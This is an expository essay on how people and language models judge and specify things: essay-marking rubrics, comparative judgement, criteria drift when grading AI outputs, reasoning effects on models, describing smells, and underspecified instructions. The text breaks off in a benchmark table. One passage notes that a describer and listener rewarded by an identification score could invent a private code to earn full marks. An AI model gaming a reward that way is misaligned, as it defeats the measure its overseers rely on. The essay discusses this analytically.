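The students in the jam study and researchers who build an admissions formula both use explicit criteria, but only the researchers can check theirs against outcomes before anyone relies on them. A student who wrote that a jam was too lumpy had no way to find out whether lumpiness goes with bad jam. The researchers can look up how earlier students did, drop a measure that predicts nothing and reverse one they had weighted in the wrong direction. The people choosing posters also had an outcome, how much they liked the poster weeks later, but it came too late to correct the reasons behind their choice.

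How people combine the criteria also matters. The jam students listed their reasons and then gave a rating by feel, which let the most recent or most quotable reason dominate. A formula gives each criterion a fixed weight. Kahneman's interviewers used a mix of the two approaches. They asked fixed questions and scored each trait separately, but made their final judgement by intuition.

People can also put some kinds of information into words more completely than others. An exam result is already a number, but a description of a face leaves out most of what identifies it.

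Like a formula, a rubric for research plans has fixed criteria and consistent arithmetic, but it usually lacks a record showing which criteria were associated with research that later succeeded. Dawes's results with equal weights suggest that the exact weights may matter little, provided that each criterion counts in the right direction. For a criterion such as "the method is ambitious", perhaps nobody knows whether meeting it should raise or lower the score.

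### Marking student work

Teachers who mark essays seldom have an outcome to check their marks against, so researchers mostly measure whether markers agree. Markers agree very little without shared criteria. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 student essays into nine grades, and gave them no criteria. Ninety-four per cent of the essays received at least seven of the nine grades. The readers' comments suggested that they disagreed because some judged mainly the ideas and others the organisation, grammar, word choice or style.

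A rubric gets markers to look for the same things. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and found that pairs of markers typically gave exactly the same score 55% to 75% of the time. Agreement was higher when the rubric was specific to the topic and when markers had training and sample answers. Even so, *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that scores still vary substantially with detailed rubrics, between markers and when one marker scores the same work on different days. Peer reviewers of scientific papers disagree in a similar way.

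The Australian education researcher D. Royce Sadler thinks that even if everyone agreed on the scores, a rubric would still leave out criteria that markers use. In *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), he distinguished the few *manifest* criteria that a marker has in mind from a much larger stock of *latent* ones, which the marker uses only when something in the work calls for them. For example, a rubric for history essays is unlikely to mention rhyme, but a marker would consider it when judging an essay written in rhyming couplets.

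In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), Sadler describes how experienced markers meet work they consider brilliant although it does not score highly on every criterion, and work that satisfies every criterion but is mediocre as a whole. Adding a missing criterion helps only until another essay needs one that is not on the list. Criteria also overlap, so a marker may penalise the same fault under both "clarity" and "structure". Sadler preferred markers to judge the work as a whole, then choose the criteria that best explain the grade. He wanted students to learn the standard by judging a wide range of work themselves.

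His critics can answer that a marker's reactions beyond the stated criteria may include a dislike of the student's handwriting or political views. A published list of criteria at least lets the student object. Students also have a fair claim to know in advance what will count.

A rubric can miss a strong preference. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 mathematics and science teachers assessed classroom activities that three AI systems had written. The rubric had four items, covering whether an activity served its learning objectives and how it handled interaction and feedback. The systems averaged 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. In their written comments, however, the teachers strongly preferred the top-scoring system's activities, calling them more creative, more relevant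 and more ready for the classroom. The rubric had no item for creativity, and the scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room to separate good activities from excellent ones.

Xu and colleagues similarly hold that experienced teachers marking exams form an impression of the argument and the use of subject language before they apply any formal criteria. Their marking system nevertheless derives a rubric for each question from the official syllabus and marking guidelines, and they report early results comparable to those of human tutors. A system can match tutors without capturing that first impression, because many of the marks depend on more ordinary features of the answer.

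### Replacing the rubric with comparisons

*Comparative judgement* is meant to keep the holistic verdict without the inconsistency. Markers compare essays in pairs, and a program uses the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one to turn the results into a score for each essay, as developers do when they train reward models. A harsh marker and a generous one can agree about which of two essays is better, so differences in severity do not affect the scores.

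Comparative judgement takes many comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) looked at 49 assessments and estimated that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 100 essays require 600 comparisons at 12 per essay, and 1,500 at 30 per essay.

The reliability figure here usually comes from this formula:

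reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared error) / variance of the estimated scores

If the scores have a variance of 2 and the average squared error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.80. In *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012), Alastair Pollitt reported reliabilities above 0.95, far higher than those of conventional essay marking. His version was adaptive, meaning that the program used early results to pair essays that seemed similar in quality, since comparing obviously mismatched essays adds little information.

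Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment objected that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure. Suppose the markers decide each comparison by tossing a coin. The essays that win their first comparisons then meet other winners, and an essay that wins again appears to have beaten a strong opponent. Over several rounds, the estimated scores spread out even though the essays' quality played no part. If this raises the variance in the example from 2 to 4 and leaves the error at 0.4, the reliability rises to 0.90 even though the markers agree no more than before. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Bramley used simulations to show that even random judgements could produce a respectable reliability figure.

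Assessors can reduce the problem by pairing essays at random. A stronger check is to have two separate groups of markers compare the same essays and see whether they produce the same order. Agreement shows only that the groups respond to the same things, which might include length or neat handwriting. A student whose essay loses a comparison also gets no explanation unless someone writes one separately.

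### Criteria that change during grading

People who grade the output of AI systems also run into Sadler's problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who build products with language models. Their task was to check a model that identified and described up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. They marked a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

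The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but they worked out many of their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of mistake they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities.

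Not all of these changes are improvements. Noticing a new kind of error teaches a practitioner something about the task, but relaxing "all" to "most" because the model keeps failing may just lower the standard to match the model's performance. The study cannot distinguish the two because it had only the practitioners' opinions on which version of a criterion was better. To stay consistent with earlier marks, one participant marked some outputs as bad without believing they were.

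Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second person's grades. The first person did not realise the instruction was ambiguous until they saw the outputs.

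When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave answers ranging from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The study was small, and each person had at most 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria might have stopped changing with more time, but they doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs and a new model makes new mistakes.

The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the errors that led people to add criteria in 2024. Criteria would still drift, because people who ask for harder work will find unfamiliar faults in it. This drift suggests that it makes sense to look at some outputs before writing a rubric. One participant recommended making everyone look at 20 examples first. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found it useful.

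### When models do worse by reasoning in words

Language models can also work through a problem in words before they answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. This is different from stating criteria, but it raises a similar question about how putting a judgement into words affects it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without this reasoning on six kinds of task where psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people perform worse. The models did consistently worse with the reasoning on three of the six.

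| Task | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string of letters follow the pattern in 15 examples? | GPT-4o | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Which of five pictures shows the face seen earlier? | GPT-4o | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | GPT-4o | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |

The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. One feature of the vehicles predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it had every label right by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it stayed at about 80%, the score it would get from the easily stated rule based on that one feature. Strong instructions to match the licence plates removed the gap, so GPT-4o had done worse because it reasoned from the wrong feature.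 The jam students may also have relied on the wrong features.

The drops varied a good deal by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only three percentage points on faces and nothing on the letter strings. The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different systems, o1-preview and GPT-4o, because o1-preview's reasoning could not be switched off.

On the other three tasks, reasoning often helped or made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions rose from about 53% to 94% on one set of sentences. Models also tended to choose better apartments from long lists of features when they reasoned, although one model often failed to answer. Liu and colleagues explain that people run out of working memory on the apartment task and models do not. The human result is doubtful, since it comes from Dijksterhuis's work on unconscious thought.

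Results are also mixed for newer models, though on different tasks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point, then falls.

 

*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended reasoning helped models see what a speaker meant beyond the literal words. But on some trick questions about physics or the scope of a phrase, the extra reasoning led them to abandon a correct first answer.

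*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Capping the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of them, and that the pattern didn't arise only because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

The effect also differs between models on the same kind of task. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning switched on when given one worked example, particularly at recognising palindromes. Gemma4-31B did equally well with or without reasoning on the easier tasks. Both are much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to those.

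Losing a learned pattern can be an advantage. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed up the letter-string result by testing whether reasoning also disrupts the social stereotypes that models pick up from text. Reasoning reduced measured bias in some cases but not in others, which limits the comparison with pattern learning.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the split. More reasoning helps when the cues it draws on are reliable. When a reasoner cannot tell which cues to trust, each further step adds noise, so it does better to commit early. This would also fit the human experiments, in which tested measures improved predictions but improvised reasons about jam made them worse. The theory gives no simple way to know in advance which cues are reliable, so a developer deciding whether an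 AI judge should reason before scoring has to test it with and without reasoning on cases with trusted verdicts.

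## Can sensory experience be described well enough to be checked?

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc, how the word "game" is used, and how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd to know the mountain's height and be unable to say it, but most people who know how a clarinet sounds can say little more than that it is woody or mellow. Later he tells the reader to describe the aroma of coffee, then asks why it can't be done, whether we lack the words, and what the missing words would be for.

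Inventing new words would not solve the problem. A new word for the aroma of fresh coffee would help only people who had already smelled coffee, and they can already say "the aroma of coffee". People who feel that something is missing may want a description that would give the experience to someone who has never had it.

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) suggests that words can't fully describe sensory experience. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision from books. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis replied that Mary gains no new fact, only an ability to recognise and imagine red. On either account, reading the books wasn't enough, and she also had to see the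 colour. Daniel Dennett disagreed and thought that someone who really knew all the physical facts would learn nothing new from seeing the tomato.

Describing a sensation well enough for a listener to identify it is a more modest aim than conveying how it feels. If one taster writes "burnt sugar and wet cardboard" and another sniffs sixteen cups and chooses the right one, the description has worked, even if the coffee smells different to each of them. Winter (2019), in *Ineffability*, likewise separates the difficulty of expressing subjective experience from that of expressing fine perceptual detail. Only identification can be scored, because nobody can directly compare two people's experiences. The test also requires samples that both people can try, which rules out sensations such as headaches.

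### Which sensations people can name

*Codability* is how readily and consistently speakers of a language name a given sensation. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, call a sensation weakly ineffable if one language cannot code it but another can, and strongly ineffable if no language can. Blue is weakly ineffable in Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. A speaker can say something looks like the shallow sea over sand, but the listener has to guess how shallow and whether the speaker means colour or texture. English has a similar gap for smells. "Stinky" and "fragrant" mostly convey whether the speaker likes a smell, and "smells like a rose" names a usual source of the smell.

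Faces may be strongly ineffable. Levinson and Majid point out that police forces and model agencies would surely have developed a special vocabulary for faces if that were easy. The verbal overshadowing experiments also used faces. One possible explanation for the difficulty is that the brain's system for recognising faces makes only the person's identity available to conscious thought. The details would then be somatic knowledge in Collins's sense, and people should be as bad at drawing a face from memory as at describing it. Another is that people can notice the details but languages have no compact way to express them, such as a word for a nose that makes an angle of 135 degrees with the forehead. In that case, a drawing or a table of measurements could convey details that a sentence can't.

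To find out whether smell is hard to describe everywhere, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, tested 313 speakers of 20 languages, three of them sign languages. Researchers who knew each language asked people to name 80 colours, 20 shapes, 20 sounds, 10 textures, 5 tastes and a booklet of scratch-and-sniff smells. In two communities people refused the tastes, mainly for fear of witchcraft. The researchers measured codability with an index that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

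D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of descriptions of one sample, and nᵢ is how many people gave description i. If ten people smell a lemon patch and six say "lemon", two "soap" and two "sweets", D is (30 + 2 + 2) / 90, or about 0.38. This is the chance that two of the ten, picked at random, gave the same description.

Since Aristotle, scholars have mostly assumed that sight is the easiest sense to talk about and that touch, taste and smell are the hardest. The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses, and none matched the assumed order exactly, though English came fairly close. Speakers of Farsi agreed completely with one another on what to call each taste, as did speakers of Lao. In Malay, shapes were the most codable and smells the least, while in Umpila, an Aboriginal language of Australia, the reverse was true.

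Smell still came last when Majid and colleagues combined the languages. Its average codability was 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 elsewhere, but the only hunter-gatherers in the sample were the Umpila speakers. *Odors Are Expressible in Language, as Long as You Speak the Right Language* (2014), an earlier study by Majid and Niclas Burenhult, gives better evidence that a language can code smells. It compared English speakers with the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people in the Malay Peninsula. The Jahai named smells as easily as colours, mostly with abstract words for a quality, like "red". The English speakers had such words for colours, but for smells they improvised comparisons with objects.

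Codability measures whether speakers agree on a name, not whether a listener could use that name to pick something out. If everyone called every smell in the booklet "nice", each smell would score a perfect 1, but a listener could not tell which one the speaker meant. One Jahai word covers the stinging smell of petrol, smoke and bat droppings, so it narrows the possibilities without identifying any of the three. The 20-language study also scored only the main word of each answer, so "light moss green" counted as "green", although "light moss" is the part that would help a listener find the right colour chip.

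### What practice and training add

Communities seem to develop words for what they make and use. In the same 20-language sample, average codability for shapes was 0.51 in communities that made patterned pottery and 0.20 in those that didn't. For sounds, it was 0.27 in communities with specialist musicians and 0.11 in those without. These are only correlations in a small sample. For instance, all the communities with patterned pottery also made leather goods, so the pottery may not explain their higher codability for shapes.

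Training seems to help English and Dutch speakers describe flavors more consistently, but only modestly and within a narrow range. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (2016), Ilja Croijmans and Majid asked wine experts, coffee experts and novices to describe wines, coffees, everyday smells and basic tastes. The wine experts described wines more consistently than the other two groups. The coffee experts had no such advantage with coffee, and neither group of experts was better than the novices at identifying everyday smells.

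Experts' descriptions carry information about the wine. In *Uncovering the Language of Wine Experts* (2020), Croijmans and colleagues trained a program on reviews by one set of writers, then tested it on reviews by another writer. It identified the wine's colour and grape variety with high accuracy. But the reviewers could see the colour and often knew the grape, so they may have based their words on the colour or the label rather than the smell or taste. Gil Morrot, Frédéric Brochet and Denis Dubourdieu showed in *The Color of Odors* (2001) that colour can influence how people describe a wine's smell. They gave 54 wine students in Bordeaux a white wine dyed red with an odourless colouring, and the students described its smell mostly with words for red wine.

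Part of a taster's training is learning which sample goes with which word. The aroma wheel that Ann Noble developed at the University of California, Davis, in the 1980s has recipes for reference samples to match its terms, such as a piece of bell pepper soaked in plain wine. Smelling that sample teaches a taster what "bell pepper" refers to, something a written definition alone would not do.

### What language models recover from text

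A model that has learned only from text has never smelled or heard anything, so its answers about sensation show how much people have managed to put in writing. It is somewhat like Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen it. Unlike Mary, the model has learned from texts that contain mistakes. Studies have found that people blind from birth can also know a good deal about how colours relate to one another.

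In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli are. The models received a written specification of each stimulus, such as the code a web page uses for a colour, along with three examples of human ratings. The table gives the reported correlations between the models' ratings and people's ratings.

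| Domain | Material | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones of slightly different loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | recordings such as "b" in "bay" | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt, sugar and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments, including the clarinet | 0.42 |

The six domains leave out smell and touch. The results are best where a number describes the stimulus. A model can work out that 71 decibels is closer to 72 than to 74 without knowing anything about loudness, but it needs to know something about human hearing to rate notes an octave apart as especially similar, which the models did. The results were worst for timbre, which covered the clarinet and other instruments. The models may not be at fault, because people also disagree. On consonants, two halves of the human group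 correlated at only 0.46, so a model at 0.57 had done about as well as the data allowed. Marjieh and colleagues had no comparable figure for how well people agreed on timbre.

Words tied to bodily experience are a harder test. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models from OpenAI and Google. The questions included how exciting the word "flower" is and how far people experience a flower through smell or through movements of the torso. For each kind of rating, the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions outside the senses and movement, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement.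 All six sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4.

Newer and larger models have narrowed this gap. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that the larger GPT models mostly followed the human pattern, although GPT-4o overrated the role of hearing and touch. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reviews work that found that training a model on some of the human ratings can also substantially improve its sensory ratings. That would suggest that some of the earlier shortfall came from a lack of practice at the rating task rather than the lack of a body.

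Models do better when the question names the quality to look for. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, sound, touch, and taste or smell. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement between groups of people. The models also gave open-ended responses to abstract words such as "justice", which a program sorted into types. No model's mix of types correlated with the human mix above 0.37, where the ceiling was over 0.9. The models relied too much on word associations and mentioned feelings too rarely. This part of the study used only abstract words, so it doesn't show how well a model would describe coffee. But it gives some reason to name the dimensions in a request ("say how bitter, how smoky and how sweet it is")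 rather than rely on the model to supply them.

A rating of how strongly people smell flowers also falls far short of describing what flowers smell like. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with 1,010 questions about smell. The best of 21 model set-ups, Claude Opus 4.6 with the most reasoning, averaged 64.4% over eight kinds of task. Models were good at saying whether a substance has a smell (up to 92%) and at choosing its main descriptor from four options (up to 80%). When they had to pick every word that applied from a list of 138, the best score was 42%, on a measure that gives partial credit. The best score for judging how similar two mixtures smell, with four possible answers, was 35%. The models treated mixtures as similar when they had many molecules in common, and got nearly every question wrong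 when two mixtures smelled alike but shared few molecules.

Makri and colleagues asked each question once with the names of the substances and once with a notation that spells out their atoms and bonds. Every model did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average. They infer that models rely mainly on what people have written about named substances, and don't work out a smell from the structure of a molecule. The gap was only 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, which is still consistent with this inference because a strong model can often identify the substance from the notation and then draw on what people have written about it.

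They also gave the models the 138-word task in 21 languages and pooled the answers, which improved the results. Pooling many answers to one question often improves accuracy even in a single language, so the improvement doesn't show that each language captures something about smell that the others miss. The descriptors in the other 20 languages were machine translations of the English ones, so words like those of Jahai could not have helped.

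### Supplying the picture, the recording or the molecule

The evidence on whether training on images helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training gave ratings closer to people's for vision, and also for touch. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was trained on images, outperformed the other models by no more on colour than on pitch, and they attributed the gain to better training on text. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because the models also differed in size and training text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, still consider such comparisons useful for separating what language contributes to a concept from what the senses contribute.

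For scoring, it matters more that an AI judge with image input can look at the object. A judge with only text can tell whether "a squat red vase with a chipped rim" is a plausible description, but a judge with a photograph can also check whether the vase is red. Audio input similarly lets a judge check a description of a clarinet's sound, and audio programs could tell a clarinet from an oboe in a clean recording well before language models existed. Images are less useful for checking descriptions of touch, smell or taste. *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which six models were shown pictures of textiles and described how the textiles felt. Their descriptions differed from people's in both sentiment and choice of words.

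Language models have no standard input for smell, but specialised programs can predict a smell from the structure of a molecule. The best known is the Principal Odor Map, which Brian Lee and colleagues published in 2023. It is a graph neural network, which treats a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as links. It gives each molecule a position on a map where molecules that smell alike should lie close together. Lee and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 molecules that perfumery databases had labelled with words such as "fruity" or "musty", then tested it on 400 new molecules that a trained panel had smelled and rated. Its predictions were closer to the panel's average ratings than the typical panel member's were.

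Such a program can predict roughly what a new molecule smells like without anyone smelling or describing it. It still depends on description, because people wrote the labels it was trained on, and whatever they could not express is missing from the data. The test also covered only single molecules, while the aroma of coffee is a mixture of hundreds. Makri and colleagues report that a later system that builds on the map predicts how similar people find two mixtures, with a correlation of about 0.78. The best language models in their own test reached about 0.35, though not on identical data.

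A specification can use a sample instead of a description. Levinson and Majid mention that the Vatican has kept a set of 30,000 labelled colour chips since the 1500s so that craftsmen can reproduce its mosaics. A coffee roaster who wants the same taste next year can freeze some beans for comparison. A sample works only for someone who already has the thing and wants another like it.

### Scoring a description by whether it identifies its object

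A tester can score a description of a smell by asking one person to describe the smell and another to pick it from a set using that description. Levinson and Majid call the result *communication accuracy*, a measure that psychologists developed for colours in the 1960s. The tester can report it as the percentage of correct choices or in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one smell out of 16 equally likely ones takes four such questions, which narrow the set to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so a perfect description carries 4 bits.

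Suppose listeners choose correctly with probability p and spread their errors evenly over the other smells. With N smells, the description carries

log₂ N − [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the uncertainty that remains once the listener has chosen. If p is 0.5, it takes one bit to say whether the choice was right. Half the time it was wrong, and identifying the right smell among the other 15 then takes another log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits, which adds 1.95 bits on average. That leaves 2.95 bits of uncertainty, so the description carried 4 − 2.95, or about 1.05 bits, roughly a quarter of the information in a perfect description.

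The percentage and the number of bits can diverge because some errors are better than others.

| What the descriptions do, with 16 smells | Correct choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always identify the smell | 100% | 4 |
| Always narrow it to two similar smells, such as lemon and lime | 50% | 3 |
| Identify it half the time, with errors spread evenly | 50% | 1.05 |
| Only separate eight pleasant smells from eight unpleasant ones | 12.5% | 1 |
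| Tell the listener nothing | 6.25% | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a program as the listener. Forty people each sniffed two scents from a set of 20 and described them aloud without naming them. The program turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and chose the scent whose catalogue entry had the most similar numbers. After a wrong guess, the person could add to the description, and the program had up to three guesses. It found the scent in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5%, compared with 15% expected from three different random guesses. It identified lemon every time but never rose, jasmine or rosemary. Its first guess was right in 9 of the 80 rounds. If the wrong first guesses had been spread evenly across the other scents, they and the correct ones together would have carried about 0.04 bits of information about the scent, out of a possible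 4.3. The real figure was probably higher, because the program often confused scents that do smell alike.

The descriptions were only part of the problem. One participant described an aromatic plant, green and fresh, that people put in stews and with chicken, and the program chose eucalyptus over rosemary. A human cook would probably have done better, but the study had no human listeners for comparison. The catalogue entries were also a handicap. The one for rosemary gave the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number but didn't describe its smell. People may also find it easier to understand a description of a smell than to produce one. An article in The Psychologist suggests that the link between smell and language is weak mainly in one direction, since people struggle to name a smell but a word such as "cinnamon" reliably brings the smell to mind.

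An identification score depends on which scents are in the set. "Floral" is enough to identify a scent if no other scent in the set is floral, which is why Zhong and colleagues chose five scents from each of four families. The score also depends on the listener, because people perceive smells differently. Androstenone, a compound in pork, smells of urine to some people, sweet to others and of nothing to many more, so any honest description of it will mislead some listeners.

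A description can also earn full marks without describing anything. The word "coffee" identifies coffee at once, and two people who have agreed to call it "number seven" will always identify it correctly. Zhong and colleagues banned names for this reason, but a describer and a listener who practise together can still settle on a private code, and a developer who used the score as a reward would give them a reason to do so.

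The score also doesn't measure whether a description is apt or evocative. "Like the first day of the school holidays" may be just right for the smell of cut grass and still be less useful than "lawn clippings" to a listener who has to choose from sixteen jars. If the user wants an apt description, someone has to judge aptness directly, for example by smelling the grass and saying which of two descriptions suits it better. People with different memories of summer may disagree.

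## Can a written instruction say enough to fix the task?

An instruction, like a description of a smell, works if the reader can use it to pick out what the writer had in mind. With an instruction, the reader has to pick it out from everything the reader could produce. An instruction can fall short in three ways.

An instruction is *ambiguous* if its words have more than one sensible reading. On a Wednesday, "book a table for next Friday" could mean in two days or in nine. An instruction may also *omit* something. "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference" is clear, but it leaves out the budget and the fact that the traveller uses a wheelchair. Finally, the stated aims may *conflict*, as in "summarise this contract in 100 words and leave nothing out". More detail can fix an ambiguity or an omission, but someone whose aims conflict has to give something up. Researchers call an instruction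 with gaps like these *underspecified*.

### The arithmetic of omission

Omissions are hard for a writer to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, and they add up quickly. Suppose an instruction leaves 20 choices open, and a well-informed reader guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99% per guess, the chance of getting everything right rises to 82%. For a 90% chance, the reader would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each guess. Real guesses are not fully independent, since a reader who knows the writer well will get many of them right together. Some mistakes also hardly matter.

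Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements and checked whether the answers met the others. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about bad weather.

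Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because models met each one less reliably when the prompt contained many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller Llama model. If failures were independent, an 85% success rate on each of 19 requirements would mean that only about 5% of answers met them all. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. Leaving requirements out is also risky, because a new version of a model may stop meeting the unstated ones. After updates, large drops in how often a requirement was met were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Yang and colleagues used a program to find the requirements worth stating and drop the rest, which made prompts over 40% shorter and slightly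 improved the results.

### Laws and contracts have the same gaps

Lawyers have long known that written rules don't settle every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this kind of uncertainty *open texture* and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and so they have not fully settled what they want. In this example, they had decided that quiet matters more than driving through the park, but not whether it matters more than children's fun.

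Hart's second reason matters for AI systems because the writer of an instruction may have no preference on a point until someone asks. A gap in the instruction is therefore not always a fact the writer forgot to mention. Similarly, the people grading AI outputs in the study by Shankar and colleagues worked out their criteria while grading. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, objected in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

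Even a rule with a number in it can leave room for interpretation. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce ordinary speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs differed significantly in how many tickets they issued and for what.

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not settle what each side must do in every circumstance. Some events are impossible to foresee, others cost too much to describe, and a court could not verify others. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that a reward for an AI system is incomplete for similar reasons. One of their examples is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A human worker would walk around the vase even though no employment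 contract mentions vases, because shared norms and the law fill in what the contract leaves out.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people more for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, so weak incentives sometimes work better. For example, if a school pays teachers by test results, they may put less effort into whatever the test leaves out.

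The parallel with contracts is looser now than in 2019. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of text about vases and how people feel about them, so a robot controlled by one would probably go around the vase. But a court can also supply a contract's missing term after a dispute and order someone to pay, and most instructions to AI systems have no comparable institution behind them.

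### Do models notice that something is missing?

Early tests examined whether models could use an instruction to choose between two readings of a task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test built from sentences with two relevant features, such as "The researcher is in the museum", which mentions a person and an indoor place. People and models saw one sentence labelled X and another labelled Y, and had to label a third. Either feature could explain the two labels, so only the instruction could show which one mattered.

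When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and the best OpenAI models of the time came close. When the researchers blanked out the name, people and the better models mostly scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. The exception was negation. People got it right every time without being told what to look for, perhaps because they share a habit of noticing "not", which made up for the missing name. With up to 20 labelled sentences in place of an instruction, the best model did better than the people.

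In AmbiBench, nobody could ask what the task was. More recent work tests whether *agents*, models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, ask questions at the right times. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Another asked about schools in northern California but named schools in the south. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the planted gaps.

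| Model | Type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
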